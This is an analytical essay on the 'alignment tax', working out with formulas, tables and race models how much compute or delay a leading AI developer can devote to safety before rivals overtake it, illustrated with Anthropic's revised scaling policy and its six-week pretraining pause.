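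Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which closed model begins each one. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era. The best open model also began the reasoning era 12 points behind on the chosen tests, compared with 36 points in the early era, so it had less ground to make up. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests for the current era, yet Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable for their own work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four over the same years.

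A company planning years ahead can't assume its present lead will grow or shrink. If it expects to need three months for safety work later, it can't rely on a three-month lead today, because a rival could erase that lead with one good release before then. Meta's return with Muse Spark cut its public lag by more than 15 months in one day.

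## Working out how large a tax a careful developer could absorb

A careful developer stays first as long as its lag is shorter than the lead it would have had without the tax. To find the largest tax it could pay, set the lag equal to a lead of L months. Effective compute multiplies by G^(L/12) in that time, and this growth has to make up for the share the developer gave to safety. Solving for the share gives:

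break-even share = 1 − G^(−L/12)

At G = 5, effective compute grows by a factor of 5^(4/12), or 1.71, in four months. A developer with a four-month lead can therefore manage with 1/1.71, or 58%, of its compute and give the other 42% to safety.

| Lead without the tax | G = 5 | G = 15 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (a typical stay in first place) | 19% | 30% | 41% |
| Four months (the best open models' average lag) | 42% | 59% | 73% |
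| Seven months (Chinese models' average lag) | 61% | 79% | 90% |

These percentages are upper limits, because a developer with a break-even tax reaches the next capability on the same day as its rival. To stay ahead by some number of months, it has to subtract those months from L before calculating the tax. A developer with a four-month lead that wants to keep two months of it can give up 24% of its compute at G = 5, 36% at G = 15 and 48% at G = 50.

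The percentages at G = 50 are high because growth that fast gives a developer with a seven-month lead almost ten times its rival's effective compute, so it can give up about 90%. At G = 5, the same lead gives it only 2.6 times as much. A developer that knows its advantage as a ratio doesn't need a growth rate. If it has twice its rival's effective compute, it can give up half at any G. A developer that knows only its lead in months should use G = 5, which gives the lowest ceiling.

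A careful developer should also plan for a shorter lead than its best guess. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be one month or seven, an average of four. If it gave up 59%, the share that a four-month lead allows at G = 15, it would fall behind half the time. To be sure of staying level, it could give up only 20%.

### A full safety budget

Real developers face several kinds of tax at once. Suppose, at G = 15, a developer gives 10% of its compute to safety, runs a one-month safety test in series and loses 2 ECI points through safety training.

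| Cost | Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 12 × ln(1/0.9) / ln 15 | 0.5 months |
| One-month test in series | Already in months | 1.0 months |
| 2 ECI points | 12 × 2/14 | 1.7 months |
| Total | | 3.2 months |

A developer that would have led by seven weeks ends up 1.6 months behind. It stays ahead by a little over three weeks if it starts with a four-month lead, and by 3.8 months if it starts with a seven-month lead.

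The total lag is the same as if the developer had given up 51% of its compute, although the developer would probably describe its policy as "10% for safety". More than half of the lag comes from the lost performance. Cutting that loss from 2 points to 1 would save 0.9 months, which is more than the developer would save by giving no compute to safety.

The performance figure is also the least certain, because it relies on the trend in ECI scores, which fits growth of about 33x a year better than 15x. If we instead calculate how much compute is needed to regain the 2 points, the figure is 2.2 months at G = 15, and the total rises to 3.7 months. The developer with a four-month lead would then be ahead by about a week and a half.

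A developer can easily count the same delay twice in a budget like this. If it used its 10% of compute to recover the lost points, the lag is 1.5 months instead of 3.2. If the safety team ran its experiments on chips that stood idle during the one-month test, that compute is already counted in the month. And if researchers kept working on the next model during the test, the test delays the release but not the company's internal progress.

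The lag can also grow from one model to the next. If all research stops for a month before each model, the developer loses about 0.4 months of software progress each time, and new chips don't restore it. By the third model, the total lag reaches 4.0 months, which eliminates the four-month lead.

### What falling behind costs

A developer can stay first and still lose money. Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market, but at G = 15 it delays a developer by only 0.4 months, which is less than any lead in the break-even table. The developer would still reach a given capability first, but its customers would pay the extra 10% on every task.

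In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike points out that even a company with no rivals would have commercial reasons to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and the company loses sales each day it delays.

Leike would accept a 10x or 100x tax on in-house alignment research. If that tax fell on all of a company's work, it would cause a lag of about 10 or 20 months at G = 15, longer than any lead in the table. It is tolerable only because it falls on a small part of the work. Leike also argues that companies should share their alignment research freely, in which case nobody loses a race by doing it expensively. But the research still has to keep up with capabilities. Otherwise, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike expects to be very hard to coordinate.

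Investors may be more patient than customers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, though one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

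### Two models of a race

The break-even calculation assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, but a rival may take more risks when it sees a chance to win, or fewer when the leader is too far ahead to catch. Researchers have modelled this with game theory, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well instead of causing a disaster.

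A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI turns out well, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI turns out well, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below the leader's level minus Δ, and its payoff is then roughly that level. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is the leader's safety level multiplied by 1 − e. The two payoffs are equal when:

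leader's safety level = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose a higher level than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader gives up capability equal to its lead, as it does when it pays the break-even tax. With e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, twice its lead. The second team could overtake only by dropping its own safety level below 0.3, and it would rather let a safer rival win. The break-even tax is therefore the limit for a leader whose rivals would accept any risk to win, but a leader can pay more if its rivals also fear a disaster.

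More teams make the race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. If e is 1 and capabilities vary over the same range as safety levels, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk is higher when teams have information about capabilities. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with two teams falls to 50%. Public rankings of AI models could therefore increase the risk, because a team that is slightly behind can see how little safety it would need to sacrifice to win.

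The winner-takes-all rule is the part of this model that fits today's companies least well. In the model, the team with the higher score always wins and nothing happens afterwards, but real companies overtake each other every few weeks.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) keeps the single prize but makes the result uncertain. In its model, each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the companies' total performance. More compute improves both performance and safety, but safety can also become harder to achieve as performance rises. If a disaster occurs, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

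In one of the paper's examples, performance rises with the square root of compute, and two identical companies each have a 50% chance of winning. If one moves 20% of its compute from performance to safety and the other doesn't react, its chance falls to 47%. Moving half its compute lowers its chance to 41%. In a race like this, a tax slightly above the break-even level makes little difference.

The other company usually does react, and in the model the effect on safety then depends on the size of the advantage. A company with an overwhelming advantage can make the outcome very safe, because its rivals have little hope of winning and it no longer needs to concentrate on performance. A small advantage can make the outcome less safe than an even race. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, explains that the company that is behind may try to catch up by giving up safety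 for performance. Its weaker precautions matter because it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Helping the more careful company isn't always a good idea. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute for a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes the outcome less safe. Helping the careful company is usually better if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but only when the winner is the only company that can cause a disaster.

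Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so the patterns are not proven. The result about overwhelming advantages also holds only if companies want nothing but the prize. A company that values better AI for its own sake may keep spending on performance after it has effectively won.

Neither model measures leads in months, so neither can show whether a given number of months is a large lead. A seven-week lead is probably small, since a rival that close has no reason to give up.

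### Plans for spending a lead

Some safety plans treat a lead as time to spend. Greenblatt distinguishes four such plans by who provides the time:

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Share that would use it all at G = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate | Ten years | Too close to 100% to be useful |
| B | The US government | One to three years | 93% to more than 99.9% |
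| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | 36% to 87% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | Whatever compute the team gets |

The compute formula is of little use for Plans A and B, because a developer can't gain ten years by moving chips between departments. Governments would have to hold back capabilities directly, and the length of the delay would depend on how long they could enforce this.

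The break-even tax describes Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over further safety work, and accepts that the handover may be rough. Under Plan D, the company's leaders offer hardly any support, and a small team does what it can with limited compute. If that team got 3% of the company's compute, the lag at G = 15 would be four days, whether the company's lead was two months or nine. A longer lead doesn't help safety if the company won't use it. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, and stresses how much depends on the people who run and work at AI companies.

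The AI 2040 roadmap works out Plan C for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, this company keeps improving its AI until the AI can do the safety research itself, then pauses. The company waits because more capable AI can do more safety work in each month of the pause. It uses most of its lead for the pause but saves some, because the AI systems that take over will also need time to proceed safely.

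An ongoing tax uses up the same lead that a pause does. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and wants to keep one month in reserve, so it can pause for five. If it also gives 20% of its compute to safety throughout, the lag at G = 15 is one month and the pause shrinks to four. The tax is worthwhile if the earlier safety work shortens the pause the company needs by more than a month. With the same tax, a company with only a one-month lead would have no time left to pause.

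If a company saves its whole lead for a pause and a rival catches up before the pause begins, the company will have neither the pause nor the early safety work.

### Paying the tax alone

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to promise a pause without knowing what rivals will do. In September 2023 the company published a safety policy that committed it to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

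Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that clear evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules. Some safeguards that the policy might have required for more capable models could also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's example is security that can stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

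The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the competitive argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive as saying that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

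Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. One is that it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers or to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". In effect, it promises to absorb up to the break-even tax and no more. The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, so a company whose rivals are seven weeks behind could reasonably decide that it doesn't have one.

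Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. It started from strong safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards and has Anthropic strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

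Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also worry about what it gives up, because a real pause would have shown convincingly that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. Other companies may now weaken their own commitments without adding the risk reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced alongside the change.

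Harsher criticism came in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the organisation that led the campaign.

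Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" is unfair, but the new policy did weaken the pledge. The competitive argument doesn't justify weakening every kind of pledge. It is a good argument against an open-ended pause, which could outlast any lead, but a much weaker one against a fixed tax. Giving 10% of compute to safety delays a developer by half a month at G = 15, which is less than a third of even a seven-week lead. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment in safety.

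Anthropic then absorbed a sizeable tax without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes the six-week delay as one of several voluntary steps.

ABC News reports a pause in pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to release, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph in full, which confirms that the pause applies to pretraining.

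The distinction matters because a delay to training is at least partly in series. If all of Anthropic's frontier work had waited, a six-week delay would have been equivalent to a compute share of 17% at G = 5 and 27% at G = 15. Adding the 6% share that Anthropic estimated for July brings the total lag at G = 15 to about seven weeks, which is how long a model typically spends in first place. The real lag is probably shorter, since researchers could keep improving existing models and testing ideas for the next one.

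Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such a delay could use up most of a two-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. According to Johnson, Anthropic has also held back some releases and limited its employees' use of one model, and it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new model to train its successors.

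A company that adopts a safety practice alone can also change what its rivals do. Amodei argues that showing that responsible practices are possible puts pressure on other companies to copy them. New recruits to Anthropic, for example, tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them to join. Amodei admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If a rival copies a safety practice, the careful company regains some of the lead it lost by adopting it. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so a developer would be unwise to count on it when working out how large a tax it can absorb.

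### When rivals pay too

If a rival also pays an alignment tax, only the difference between the two taxes affects the lead:

net lag in months = 12 × ln((1 − rival's share) / (1 − own share)) / ln G

At G = 15, a company that gives 20% of its compute to safety falls one month behind a rival that gives nothing, but only half a month behind a rival that gives 10%. If both give 20%, both reach new capabilities a month later and neither gains on the other.

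A rival's tax also raises the break-even share. With a four-month lead at G = 15, the careful company can absorb a tax of 59% if its rival has none and 68% if its rival's tax is 20%.

The gain is much larger when an agreement includes all of the closest competitors. At G = 15, a leading American company that is seven weeks ahead of the next one can give up at most 30% of its compute. If all the leading American companies accepted the same tax, the nearest competitors outside the agreement would be Chinese companies about seven months behind, and the ceiling would rise to 79%. At G = 5, it would rise from 19% to 61%.

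The American companies would then have no lead over China, which Amodei would not accept. He opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the lead might shrink more slowly than calculated, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy if the American companies slowed down.

Companies would also need to know that their rivals were accepting the tax they had promised. A company that promised a 20% tax and secretly accepted only 10% would gain about 16 days at G = 15, or about a third of a seven-week lead. An outsider could easily mistake that gain for better research or a lucky release date.

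An agreement between competitors to slow down may also be illegal, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts deals in which rivals agree to hold back their products. A company can accept an alignment tax alone without that risk, but it might need a government's approval to agree on a common tax with its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models and proposed that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together.

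Legislation could avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested two forms of legislation. One would limit the compute companies use for AI research and development. The other would stop them from training or deploying more capable models until they had developed matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

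If a law halved every company's research compute, all of them would reach new capabilities 3.1 months later at G = 15, and their order would stay the same however well they did their safety work. If a law instead made each company wait until its safeguards were ready, a company that needed one month would gain two months on a rival that needed three. A careful developer could then extend its lead because its earlier spending on safety would shorten its wait.
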